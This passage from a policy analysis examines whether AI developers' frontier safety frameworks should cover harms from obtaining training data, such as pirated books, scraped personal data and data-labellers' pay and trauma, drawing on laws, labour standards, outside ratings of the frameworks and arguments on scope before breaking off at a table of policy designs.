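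California's two laws separate model dangers from training data almost exactly as the companies do. SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage dangers from their models but requires little disclosure about their data. AB 2013 requires some disclosure about the data, without any duty to assess or manage danger. Neither law requires developers to disclose what data workers earned or whether the work injured them.

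### Labour and human rights standards

The broadest standard for data work is the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, every company should avoid harming people's rights, look for such harms in its own operations and supply chain, act on what it finds, and report how it deals with those harms. The Principles are not a treaty and do not bind companies by themselves.

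A company's responsibilities depend on its part in the harm. If a developer demands 10,000 ratings of violent answers by Friday, and the supplier can deliver them only by cancelling workers' breaks, the developer has contributed to any resulting injury and should help to remedy it. If the developer gave the supplier enough time and money but the supplier underpaid its staff anyway, the developer may be linked to the harm without having contributed to it. It should still use its influence over the supplier, but the principles do not expect it to provide the remedy itself.

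Under the UN principles, a harm's severity depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether it can be put right. The frontier safety frameworks use similar considerations, but the principles do not require anyone to show that a powerful model made the harm possible. Lasting trauma among labellers could therefore be a high priority under the principles, although it fails the frameworks' requirement that a harm be new.

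The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published due diligence guidance for AI in 2026. It applies the OECD's six general steps for responsible business to the AI supply chain: a company should adopt a policy, identify harms, prevent or reduce them, track the results, report on them, and help provide a remedy where appropriate. Unlike the frontier laws, the guidance can apply from the point where a company buys data or labelling. It is also voluntary. A union can complain to the contact point that each participating government maintains under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The contact point can offer mediation but cannot order a developer to pay compensation.

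Such duties tend to fall under supplier oversight, as they do at Anthropic. Its suppliers must follow a Vendor Code of Conduct that covers labour rights, human rights and responsible sourcing, and must apply equivalent standards to their own suppliers. Anthropic describes the code under cybersecurity and does not mention it in its account of how it identifies AI risks.

The International Labour Organization, the UN agency that sets labour standards, has been working on a standard for people who find work through digital platforms. In June 2025, its member governments, employers and unions decided on a binding convention with a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. The draft covered pay, safety, the use of automated systems to manage workers, and the suspension of accounts. It would protect workers whether or not the law classed them as employees,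 which matters for data workers on platforms such as Outlier.

An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, which must then apply it through their own laws. A labeller in Nairobi would benefit if Kenya ratified the convention and enforced it against the platform that pays her. The developer that uses her labels could then face higher prices, but it would have no new duty to mention her in its safety framework.

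## What have outside assessments found about coverage?

Outside assessors have found that AI developers' safety frameworks cover few risks and rarely explain what they leave out. But most assessors compare the frameworks with a list of dangers from capable models, so a company loses no marks for ignoring the authors and workers who produced its training data. The main exception is a transparency index that scores developers on what they disclose about their data sources and the conditions of data workers. Developers earn points for disclosing their practices, whether or not they treat people well.

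### Ratings of the frameworks

One of the most detailed ratings comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examines the same twelve frameworks that METR compared. It assesses what each company had committed to do, and how this compared with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. Anthropic, for example, scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in these areas, which count equally, for an average of about 34%.

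That was the highest score. Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have received only 54%, so the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard. Still, most companies could triple their scores by adopting one another's practices.

Nine of the twelve companies monitored between two and four areas of risk, and most did not explain their choice. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for justifying what they left out. Cohere said it omitted nuclear weapons and AI that copies itself because research on these dangers was immature.

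Stelling and colleagues criticize OpenAI and Meta for publishing criteria for choosing risks without explaining why the excluded risks fail to meet them. The criticism is a little unfair to OpenAI, which did give reasons for dropping persuasion and demoting nuclear weapons. But it does apply to harms from obtaining training data, because neither company has explained why it leaves them out.

The companies did even worse at looking for unfamiliar kinds of risk, with none scoring above 10%. The researchers had in mind open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed list of dangers. Even if a company did this very well, it would not discover that training data had come from a pirated library.

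The rating also leaves out how companies obtain their data. Stelling and colleagues suggest that a framework should cover four areas: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A company could cover all four without considering how it obtained its data. Covering less-than-catastrophic harms doesn't seem to raise a company's score much either. Cohere names discrimination and child sexual exploitation in its framework but scored 7% for identifying risks. It also did badly in the other three parts of the rating, so its low overall score has several causes.

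The scores measure written commitments, not what companies do. The researchers assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which is no longer current. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on more than their frameworks. For its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

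One indicator, risk identification, measures whether a company looks for risks systematically, through literature reviews, red teaming and several kinds of threat modelling. A thorough literature review would turn up research on copyright and data work, so an expert could mark a company down for ignoring it. But none of the 37 indicators mentions either subject. The institute publishes grades only for whole domains, so readers cannot see how a company did on risk identification alone. Grades in the safety frameworks domain, which includes risk identification, ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute took this domain's indicators from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence, so the two ratings are not independent.

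The indicator closest to covering harms from obtaining training data is user privacy, which measures how well a company protects its users' data from extraction, exposure or inappropriate use by models. It might apply to a company that trains on private chats without proper notice, but it does not clearly apply when a crawler copies a patient's forum posts, because the patient may never have used the company's products.

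The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its assessment of current harms probably understates them. It lists several harms that its tests miss, including self-harm and damage to education and the environment, but the list doesn't mention copyright or the treatment of data workers.

Another indicator records whether a company signed the EU's code of practice, but signing has little influence on the final grades. Mistral signed the whole code and came last, two places below xAI, which rejected the copyright chapter.

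### How OpenAI came to cover 3 of 24 risk types

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's framework with a much wider list of risks. They used *affordance analysis*, a method for working out what an object lets or leads people to do. Applied to a policy, it separates what the company must do from what it is only asked, encouraged or allowed to do.

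Coggins and colleagues took their list of risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of more than 1,600 risks that researchers have described. The database has seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious actors, divided into 24 subdomains. They found that OpenAI's framework calls for evaluation of some risks in only three of the 24 subdomains.

OpenAI also has three tracked categories, but they do not correspond one to one with the three subdomains.

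| OpenAI's tracked category | Matching subdomain in the repository |
|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm |
| Cybersecurity | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Governance failure; AI possessing dangerous capabilities |

The framework calls for research, but not systematic evaluation, in three more subdomains: competition between developers, AI pursuing its own goals, and lack of capability or robustness. OpenAI can evaluate risks in the other 18, but the framework doesn't call for it. Coverage is incomplete even in the three subdomains where the framework does call for systematic evaluation. For example, the weapons subdomain includes lethal autonomous weapons and powerful explosives, but the framework covers neither.

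The count is sound, but the subdomains differ greatly in size and importance, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI ignores seven-eighths of the danger from AI. The count also describes only one document, and Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI tested two of its 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, for bias, false statements and other problems outside the framework.

The title's claim that the framework guarantees nothing depends on a strict standard. The researchers treat every safeguard as a request because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, can overrule the company's safety advisers. Almost any voluntary policy would fail this test. The researchers also describe Altman as co-leading the board committee that oversees such decisions, although he left it in September 2024.

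### Where wider catalogues put data-sourcing harms

None of the repository's 24 subdomains is named after copyright or data work, but three are related. The privacy subdomain includes "obtaining" sensitive information, which could cover scraping a patient forum. The subdomain on inequality and declining job quality could cover both an underpaid data labeller and an office worker whose job a model has made worse. The subdomain on the devaluation of human effort fits a novelist who loses readers to AI-generated books better than one whose book a company downloaded but never used. Coggins and colleagues count all three among the 18 subdomains where OpenAI's framework doesn't call for evaluation.

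The repository can therefore include harms from obtaining data, but only spread across broader subjects. Someone who checked a framework against the 24 headings would notice that it omitted privacy and job quality, but might miss its omission of pirated books.

The repository also classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI causes it, whether the harm is intended, and whether it arises before or after deployment. In the first version, from 2024, about 65% of the risks arose after deployment and 10% before. These are percentages of the risks researchers have described, not of harms that have occurred. Timing also doesn't separate data-sourcing harms from output harms, since either kind can arise before or after a model's release.

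The International AI Safety Report, a review of research written for governments by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has moved away from these harms. Its first full edition, in January 2025, had separate sections on privacy and on copyright infringement. It grouped them with effects on jobs, the environment and market concentration as "systemic risks", using the term more broadly than the EU does. The section on labour was about AI replacing workers, while data labelling was mentioned as "ghost work" in a discussion of the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research.

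For the second edition, in February 2026, the experts narrowed the scope to emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped the separate sections on privacy and copyright and kept only two systemic risks, effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The labour section still covers AI's effects on jobs but not the conditions of the people who prepare data for AI.

Because of its narrower scope, the 2026 edition contains less about data-sourcing harms than its predecessor. The narrower scope has a reasonable purpose, since it lets the experts study fast-changing dangers in more depth and leave other subjects to other reviews. It does not imply that they considered the copyright problem solved. But it brings the review closer to the companies' way of choosing risks, which also starts from what the most capable models can do.

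### What developers disclose about their data

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) looks at these harms more directly. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can build products on. The index scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, giving one point for each piece of information a developer adequately disclosed. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

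Twelve of the indicators concern how developers acquire data.

| Subject | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Methods | How it acquires data |
| Public datasets | The five largest sources |
| Web crawling | The crawler's name and how site owners can opt out |
| Users' data | The five largest sources, and how users learn of the practice |
| Licensed data | The five largest sources, and details of payment |
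| Data that people create for the model | The five largest sources; the instructions to workers; and the workers' pay, location and protections |
| Data generated by models | The five largest sources, and the purpose |

Unlike the safety ratings, this list explicitly covers data work. It also covers licensing, though no indicator directly addresses whether a developer used pirated works or scraped personal data about people who are not its users.

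On average, developers earned 31% of these points, or fewer than four out of 12. IBM earned all 12, AI21 Labs 11 and Writer seven. No other developer earned more than four. The next table shows these results alongside the two safety ratings for the five companies that all three projects scored.

| Developer | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Overall grade, Future of Life Institute | Data acquisition, Wan and colleagues |
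|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | 3 of 12 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | 1 of 12 |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | 4 of 12 |
| Google | 20% | C | 4 of 12 |
| xAI | 16% | F | 0 of 12 |

OpenAI came second among these companies in both safety ratings but disclosed less about its data than Meta or Google did. Five companies are too few to establish a general pattern, and the projects assessed them at different times. But the results show that a company can do comparatively well on safety ratings while disclosing almost nothing about where its data came from.

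IBM earned full marks, so it met the indicator on workers' pay, location and protections. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not meet it, because they earned no points for data acquisition.

A point in the index is evidence of openness, not of good conduct. A developer could get the point for data work by disclosing that it paid labellers $2 an hour and offered no counselling, while a developer that paid them well but didn't disclose it would not get the point. A developer could also get the point for public datasets by naming its five largest sources, even if one of them was a collection of pirated books.

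Wan and colleagues also give points on some indicators to a developer that says it lacks the information and names the company that has it. This is fair when a developer rents its computers and cannot measure the electricity they use. If the same rule applied to data work, a developer could earn a point by naming the contractor that sets the workers' pay, without finding out how much they were paid. Naming the contractor would still help outsiders, since developers rarely name their suppliers.

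Developers give several reasons for disclosing so little. Google argues that attackers could tamper with its training data if they knew where it came from. This could justify withholding the names of some websites, but it does not explain withholding what a company pays data workers. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said only that the information was proprietary. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits give developers a reason to withhold information.

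Commercial pressure can also raise a developer's score. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may take on some of the legal risk when they build products on a model. IBM's advertising contrasts its models with others trained on pirated data.

The researchers also found that Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others did not explain in their privacy policies whether or how they remove a user's data from the training data when the user asks them to delete it.

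### Are developers becoming less open?

The index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that 2025 was the first year the researchers changed the indicators. Only nine of the 100 stayed exactly the same, 55 were new, and many of the rest became stricter. The group of companies also changed.

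Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% the year before. Lower participation can reduce the scores, because a company that writes its own report can reveal things that outsiders could not have found. The researchers compiled the 2025 reports on Anthropic and Mistral themselves, although both companies had supplied their own in 2024.

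Even so, some of the decline is real. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years received lower scores. OpenAI fell from 49 to 35, and Meta fell from 60 to 31. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before, such as the instructions Meta gives to people who create training data.

Disclosure about data labour is harder to track separately. The 2023 index found every company opaque about it. Disclosure improved in 2024, partly because several companies said they used no human labour to create their data. In 2025 the researchers merged the index's data labour category into data acquisition, so a company's score in that category can now rise because it names more datasets, even if it discloses nothing more about its workers.

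The 2025 scores are for models that companies released by May of that year, before the EU began requiring summaries of training data. Wan and colleagues expect the requirement to improve later scores, because they designed their indicators to match the categories in the EU's template. Scores may improve only on the sources of the data, since the template does not require developers to publish what they or their contractors pay data workers.

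## Should safety frameworks cover data-sourcing harms?

There is a good case that data-sourcing harms matter and that developers should have binding policies on them. The case for putting those policies in the same document as catastrophic risk is weaker. People who argue about the scope of AI safety often treat these three claims as one, but it is possible to accept some and reject others. For example, a novelist might think a company wronged her by pirating her book and want it to adopt an enforceable rule against doing so again, but be content for that rule to be in its copyright policy.

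Few writers have addressed this exact question. Developers defend their focus on catastrophe in general terms, and most critics want the frameworks to cover more of what models do, not how companies obtain data. Several of the arguments here are therefore reconstructed from related debates.

### Scarce attention

Developers defend a narrow scope mainly by arguing that attention is limited. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want to concentrate on the most serious risks. OpenAI presented its 2025 revision as "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

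The argument that covering data-sourcing harms would take attention from other risks is strongest for a company's senior leaders. If the OpenAI leaders who recommend safeguards had ten hours to consider a launch and spent four on book licences, they would have six left to decide whether the model could help someone make a virus. OpenAI also expects the work on safeguards to grow. It wrote in 2025 that safeguards for stronger models would require a new level of planning and coordination across the company.

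At lower levels of a company, attention is easier to divide because different people do the work. The lawyers who negotiate with publishers do not test models for dangerous biological capabilities, so giving the lawyers more work takes little time from the people who run those tests.

A harm's likelihood should also affect how much attention it gets. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that a model will contribute to an attack costing $500 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year. If copying books were certain to cost authors $600 million a year, the copying would have the larger expected cost. A company might still be right to worry more about the attack, because the $500 billion leaves out deaths and society might not recover. But it would have to consider how likely each harm is, and OpenAI's severity threshold is based only on how large a harm would be.

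Even if a company fully accepts the argument, that is only a reason to keep book licences off one committee's agenda, and the company still needs a policy on them.

### Depth before breadth

Some critics think the frameworks fail even at preventing catastrophe. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of very capable AI. Their views are not necessarily MIRI's.

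Collman and colleagues compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A sensible person avoids the mines she can detect, tries to get better at detecting them, and allows for mines she cannot yet detect. They found that companies mostly attempt the first. The companies list dangers they can foresee but do not estimate the total risk, including from dangers nobody has thought of. None of the five frameworks included a process for estimating the probability of disaster, whereas NASA often publishes both such estimates and the level of risk at which it would stop.

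OpenAI has since replaced the framework they reviewed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version clearly better but still "totally inadequate". One complaint is that OpenAI generally did not specify how confident it must be that a safeguard works.

Collman and colleagues do not discuss copyright or data work, but their criticism suggests an argument for assessing a few harms well rather than covering many. If a company cannot estimate how likely its model is to help cause a pandemic, it should work on that before it adds a chapter on book licences. Listing 20 harms would not make anyone safer if the framework said little about how likely any of them were.

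However, the frameworks in the review were already narrow and still lacked those estimates. Later changes at Anthropic also had little to do with breadth. The company's Risk Reports address part of the criticism, but it has also dropped its original commitment, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic explains the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, rather than by saying that its policy covered too many harms.

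Collman and colleagues also want companies to assume that they have missed something important. They have unforeseen catastrophes in mind, so their advice doesn't support widening the list to cover acts such as downloading a shadow library, which a company does knowingly.

### What money can repair

OpenAI and Meta favour including risks in their safety frameworks when the harm would be immediate or irreparable. Neither has publicly applied this criterion to copyright, but it suggests an argument for leaving copyright out. A court can order a company that copied a novel without permission to pay the author. But if a model helps someone release a virus, no payment can compensate the people who die, and the damage may exceed everything the company owns. On this view, a company should take its strictest precautions where compensation is impossible, and can leave other harms to the courts.

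This is a reasonable argument about copyright, but it relies on compensation working better than it does in practice. An author can't claim anything until she learns that a company copied her book. Even then, she may not qualify for payment, as many authors found with Anthropic's settlement. Prevention can also be much cheaper. A company that pays $3,000 for pirating a book it could have bought for $25 spends 120 times as much.

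The argument fails for psychological injury. If a labeller keeps picturing a scene he read at work, money could pay for treatment and replace his lost wages, but it could not remove the memory, and the treatment might not work. Money also cannot restore the privacy of a patient whose medical history a company has exposed. If harms should be prevented because they are irreparable, these should be too.

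Trauma among a few dozen workers is a far smaller harm than a pandemic, and a defender of the narrow scope could reply that this justifies giving pandemics priority. That argument depends on the size of the harms, so it would apply even if both were equally hard to repair.

### Measurable triggers

OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it can measure the relevant abilities by testing a model. The best reason for this rule is that people can check whether a company has kept a measurable promise. If a company promises to withhold a model that can complete a particular set of laboratory tasks, its staff and outside reviewers know what to look for. A promise to respect creators is harder to check. Vague promises about authors might also make readers more tolerant of vague promises about weapons, though the companies do not make this argument.

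But the frameworks themselves rely heavily on judgement. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety, and it no longer organizes its recommendations around fixed safety levels. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

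Numerical thresholds involve judgement too. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh examined the first version of Anthropic's policy, which defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. She found no rigorous justification for such figures and asked why the line should be at 10,000 deaths rather than 100,000. She also warned that a company could argue for a higher number to escape stricter rules.

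Capability tests cannot detect pirated books or unpaid wages, but a company could use other measurable triggers, such as a missing receipt for a book or hours a labeller spent in training without pay.

### Courts, regulators and borders

Another argument is that courts, labour inspectors and data protection regulators are better placed to deal with data-sourcing harms. This argument is also largely a reconstruction.

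A court can order a company to disclose its records, hear from the author suing it, and award her damages. A company that ruled on its own copying would have a conflict of interest. Copyright law is also unsettled. Judges Alsup and Chhabria, for example, disagreed over market dilution, and a company that wrote one judge's view into its safety framework might have to revise the framework after an appeal.

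OpenAI used similar reasoning when it dropped persuasion from its framework. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society had to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but wrote that this did not get OpenAI "off the hook".

The same reply applies to data. Many countries already make it a crime to build a biological weapon, but developers still take precautions because they control what their models will do and can prevent harm that a court could only punish afterwards. A company has at least as much control over what its staff download as over what its models do.

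Courts and regulators also protect people unevenly. An American author who registered her copyright in time can sue an American company with a reasonable hope of payment. Cross-border cases are harder, as Getty Images and the British regulator that fined Clearview AI both found.

Data workers may find it even harder to hold a developer responsible. A labeller in Nairobi might work for a Kenyan subcontractor of an American data company without knowing which developer will use her labels. If the work makes her ill, she has to identify the developer, persuade a court that it is responsible, and perhaps enforce the judgment in another country. The developer could prevent much of this difficulty by applying the same rules to every supplier, wherever the supplier's workers live.

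However, the labeller probably could not sue over a promise in a voluntary safety framework either. Weak enforcement across borders is a good reason to give her rights she can enforce, such as terms in her own contract, but not to add a paragraph about her to a document that consists mainly of the company's commitments to itself.

### The political use of the word "safety"

Arguments for a wider scope often start from how the word "safety" influences where money and political attention go. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson argued that technical experts should not decide alone which risks and harms matter.

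Decisions about which harms to cover have practical effects. In 2023 the British government committed £100 million to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 it renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Companies' choices can also affect legislation, as the frontier laws show.

Anthropic's chief executive proposed further legislation in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The proposal's five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. None is specifically about how companies obtain data.

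Researchers use the word "safety" more broadly than the companies' frameworks do. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed mostly peer-reviewed research and found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems. They warn that tying safety to existential risk could exclude some researchers and create resistance among people who doubt predictions of such risk. Their findings support a broader use of the word, but they offer less support for covering harms to authors and data workers, because the areas they highlight, such as making models resistant to deliberately misleading inputs, concern how systems behave.

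In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argued that testers cannot judge safety from a model's capabilities alone, because harm also depends on social context. A chatbot might answer medical questions accurately in a test and still hurt patients who misunderstand it. They proposed evaluating a system's capabilities, people's interactions with it and its wider effects on society. Their list of harms includes exploitative practices in obtaining and preparing data.

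Researchers at a leading developer have therefore treated harmful data-sourcing practices as a safety problem. But listing a harm in research does not oblige a developer to prevent it, and Google's safety framework still does not cover harms from data sourcing.

The argument about political attention is weaker for copyright than for labour. Authors and publishers have won a large settlement and gained some protection from EU rules, and the label "safety" played little part in either. Data workers have had less success, so they might gain more from the attention the label attracts.

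### Safety as a shield against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use protective technologies to avoid or shape regulation. They adapt legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between making existing laws less burdensome and influencing future ones.

Synthetic data is training material that a computer generates. A developer may present it as a way to protect privacy, and also use it to try to avoid existing legal requirements to obtain consent or credit sources. If a model trained on thousands of novels writes new stories for use as training data, the novelists may find it harder to trace their contribution.

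Safety evaluations can help companies influence future laws. By promising to act if a test reveals a danger, companies can present themselves as the technical authorities and make self-governance look sufficient. Yew and Judge note that in 2024 Amodei cited the immaturity of evaluation science as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. In another example, Google told EU officials that prioritizing privacy-enhancing technologies would make it hard to show compliance with proposed rules on datasets.

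Yew and Judge also think that techniques for making models behave well can hide the workers who write examples or rate answers. If a company presents such a technique as automatic, the public may not realise that it depends on these workers.

Yew and Judge do not claim that these technologies fail to protect people, and they do not show how many laws companies have prevented. Companies do not always resist regulation. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei lists California's SB 53 among Anthropic's costly decisions in favour of safety. The same post reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill that would override significant parts of state law. thezvi's next account, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes Amodei as opposed to broad federal pre-emption.

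If Yew and Judge are right, extending voluntary frameworks to cover authors and data workers could make matters worse, because companies could use promises about authors to discourage laws on copying, just as they can use promises about weapons to discourage laws on weapons. Their argument therefore supports duties that a court or regulator can enforce, rather than longer voluntary frameworks.

### Harms that developers cause themselves

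When a company's own staff download a pirated library, the company can't share responsibility with an outside attacker, as it can when a terrorist misuses its model. Some harms from obtaining training data have also already happened. OpenAI notes that new risks may call for significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". If a company takes expensive precautions against harms that may never occur, it should surely stop causing harms that are already occurring.

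This is a reconstruction, but it fits something the companies believe. Amodei writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He has safeguards, testing and careful training in mind, but where to obtain books is also one of those choices, and it is much easier to change because buying books doesn't require a scientific breakthrough.

The argument also avoids the problem that led Anthropic to weaken its commitment to pause. A company that pauses alone may not reduce catastrophic risk if its competitors carry on. But if Anthropic does not pirate a novel, the novelist suffers one fewer infringement whatever OpenAI does, though Anthropic might lose an advantage to a competitor that takes books for free.

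A careful company might influence its competitors. Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies often become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He does not apply the idea to data sourcing, but an engineer could as easily choose an employer because it pays its data workers well.

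There are two good objections to covering data-sourcing harms in safety frameworks. First, people disagree about whether some of the conduct is harmful, and two federal judges have found training on books to be fair use. The case for covering piracy and unpaid wages is stronger than the case for covering training on books a company has bought. Second, even when a company is plainly to blame for a harm, a different policy can cover it. A hospital should pay its nurses properly, for example, but its surgical checklist doesn't need to include wages.

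### Better data and safer models

Bad data practices can also make a model more dangerous. A company that does not know where its training data came from will find it harder to check whether someone has tampered with it or whether it contains instructions for making weapons. Rushed workers may label dangerous answers as harmless. The British government used part of this argument in 2023 when it recommended auditing training data.

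Suppose a developer pays people to judge 10,000 answers about chemistry but gives them so little time that they misjudge 5%. The model then learns from 500 wrong judgements. If longer, better-paid shifts would halve the errors, a fair labour policy would also be a safety measure.

This argument fits the existing frameworks best, because it concerns what the model will do. But there is little evidence linking working conditions to model safety. The studies by Fairwork and Equidem examined the workers' pay, treatment and health, not the models that came from their work.

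A rule against unreliable data also protects people only when harming them would make the model worse. A pirated novel contains the same sentences as a purchased copy, so the rule does nothing for the novel's author. An underpaid labeller may still do excellent work. A company that wanted only accurate labels could even dismiss workers who became too distressed to concentrate, which would improve the data but leave those workers worse off.

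### Law-breaking and trust

Outsiders cannot verify much of what a developer does, so they have to decide how far to trust it. A company's conduct under existing law is arguably useful evidence for that decision. If a company downloads millions of pirated books when it could have bought many of them, it is harder to believe that it will keep a voluntary promise to delay a profitable model.

Developers revise these promises often. By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy, five of them that year. Anthropic has also admitted small breaches, such as finishing one set of evaluations three days late, and said it would track its compliance better. These admissions are somewhat reassuring, because a company that reports trivial failures may be more likely to report serious ones. Calvin is more concerned about changes to the promises themselves, including Anthropic's removal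 of its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop.

But past piracy is limited evidence about future safety decisions. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and an unreliable company is twice as likely to pirate books as a reliable one. When she learns that the company pirated books, she should lower her estimate of the chance that it is reliable from a half to a third. She should trust the company substantially less, but she should not treat all its other promises as worthless.

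A company may also take risks with civil lawsuits that it would not take with a pandemic. Amodei defended Anthropic's record to Calvin by pointing out that the company had delayed a model called Mythos and refused to sell to companies based in China. He conceded that a critic could suggest ulterior motives for those decisions.

If developers' conduct under the law affects trust in them, they should disclose enough about their data for outsiders to judge that conduct. They could do this in a copyright report or a supplier audit, since outsiders can use the information equally well wherever developers publish it.

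### Small harms that accumulate

A harm may be too small to count as catastrophic and still contribute to a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh objected that Anthropic's original definition covered only devastation "directly caused by an AI model". It could therefore miss several models that were dangerous only in combination, or misinformation that gradually destroyed trust in democratic institutions. Her *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes how smaller disruptions could weaken a society until an otherwise manageable shock brought it down.

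One could apply this to books or newspapers, though Kasirzadeh does not. If AI companies use news articles without paying and then attract many of the newspapers' readers, local papers could close, leaving fewer reporters to check rumours. In the next epidemic, people would then have more trouble finding out which treatments work. Many acts of copying together may therefore make deaths more likely, even though no single act causes them.

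This argument would leave a framework with no clear limit, because almost any harm could contribute to a disaster through a long enough chain of causes. Kasirzadeh suggests modelling complex causal chains, but acknowledges that predicting indirect effects over a long period would be enormously difficult. In the newspaper example, much of the damage might also come from retrieval rather than training.

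Anthropic's framework has since become more open to indirect harm through its sabotage threshold. A company could in principle treat the gradual loss of reliable news the same way, though it would need much better evidence of the connection.

Kasirzadeh, too, allows for more than one document. She recommends revising the frameworks, but also suggests adding further frameworks for catastrophic risk or building them into regulation.

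### One document or several?

The table shows how far each argument supports the three claims. The ratings are an original analysis and take the replies into account.

| Argument | Do the harms matter? | Should developers have binding policies? | Should those policies be in the safety framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention is scarce | No bearing | No bearing | Against |
| Depth should come before breadth | No bearing | No bearing | Weakly against |
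| Courts can compensate later | Makes some copying less urgent, but not trauma | Weakly against for copying only | Against for copying only |
| Thresholds need measurable triggers | No bearing | No bearing | Against using capability thresholds |
| Courts and regulators are better placed | No bearing | Weakly against where enforcement works | Against |
| The word "safety" attracts money and attention | No bearing | Weakly for | For, especially for labour |
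| Companies use safety to avoid regulation | No bearing | For, if outsiders can enforce them | Against relying on a voluntary framework |
| Developers cause the harms themselves | For | For | No bearing |
| Better data makes models safer | Weakly for | For some practices | For those practices |
| Law-breaking reduces trust | Weakly for | For | Weakly for |
| Small harms accumulate | For | Weakly for | Weakly for |

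The best reason to cover data-sourcing harms in the safety framework is that companies often give it stronger internal oversight than their other policies. For example, an engineer who saw a colleague downloading pirated books might benefit from a reporting channel like the one Anthropic provides for breaches of its framework. But a company could set up the same oversight for a separate data policy, so this is a reason to oversee both equally, not necessarily to combine them in one document.

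Combining the subjects could also discourage companies from accepting either set of duties. xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. If the code had required companies to accept every chapter or none, xAI might have signed it all or refused it all. Meta's refusal to sign any chapter suggests that complete refusal is a real possibility.

A company that handles data in separate documents may publish a detailed safety framework on weapons and point to "other policies" on data that impose few duties. Authors and data workers would then have little protection, even though the company had a good reason to keep the subjects apart. The arguments for a narrow safety framework are therefore most persuasive when a company has binding rules on data elsewhere. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet published such rules for the books already in its collections or for the pay of its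 data workers.

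## How could a safety policy take in data-sourcing harms?

A developer could bring data-sourcing harms into its safety policy by requiring a check before anyone obtains each collection of text or assigns each batch of data work, and by giving someone the power to refuse. It could put these checks in its frontier safety framework, a separate policy, or one part of a wider policy. The designs and rules below are illustrations, not proposals from any developer.

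### Three designs

| | New risk areas in the frontier safety framework | A separate data policy | One umbrella policy with separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|
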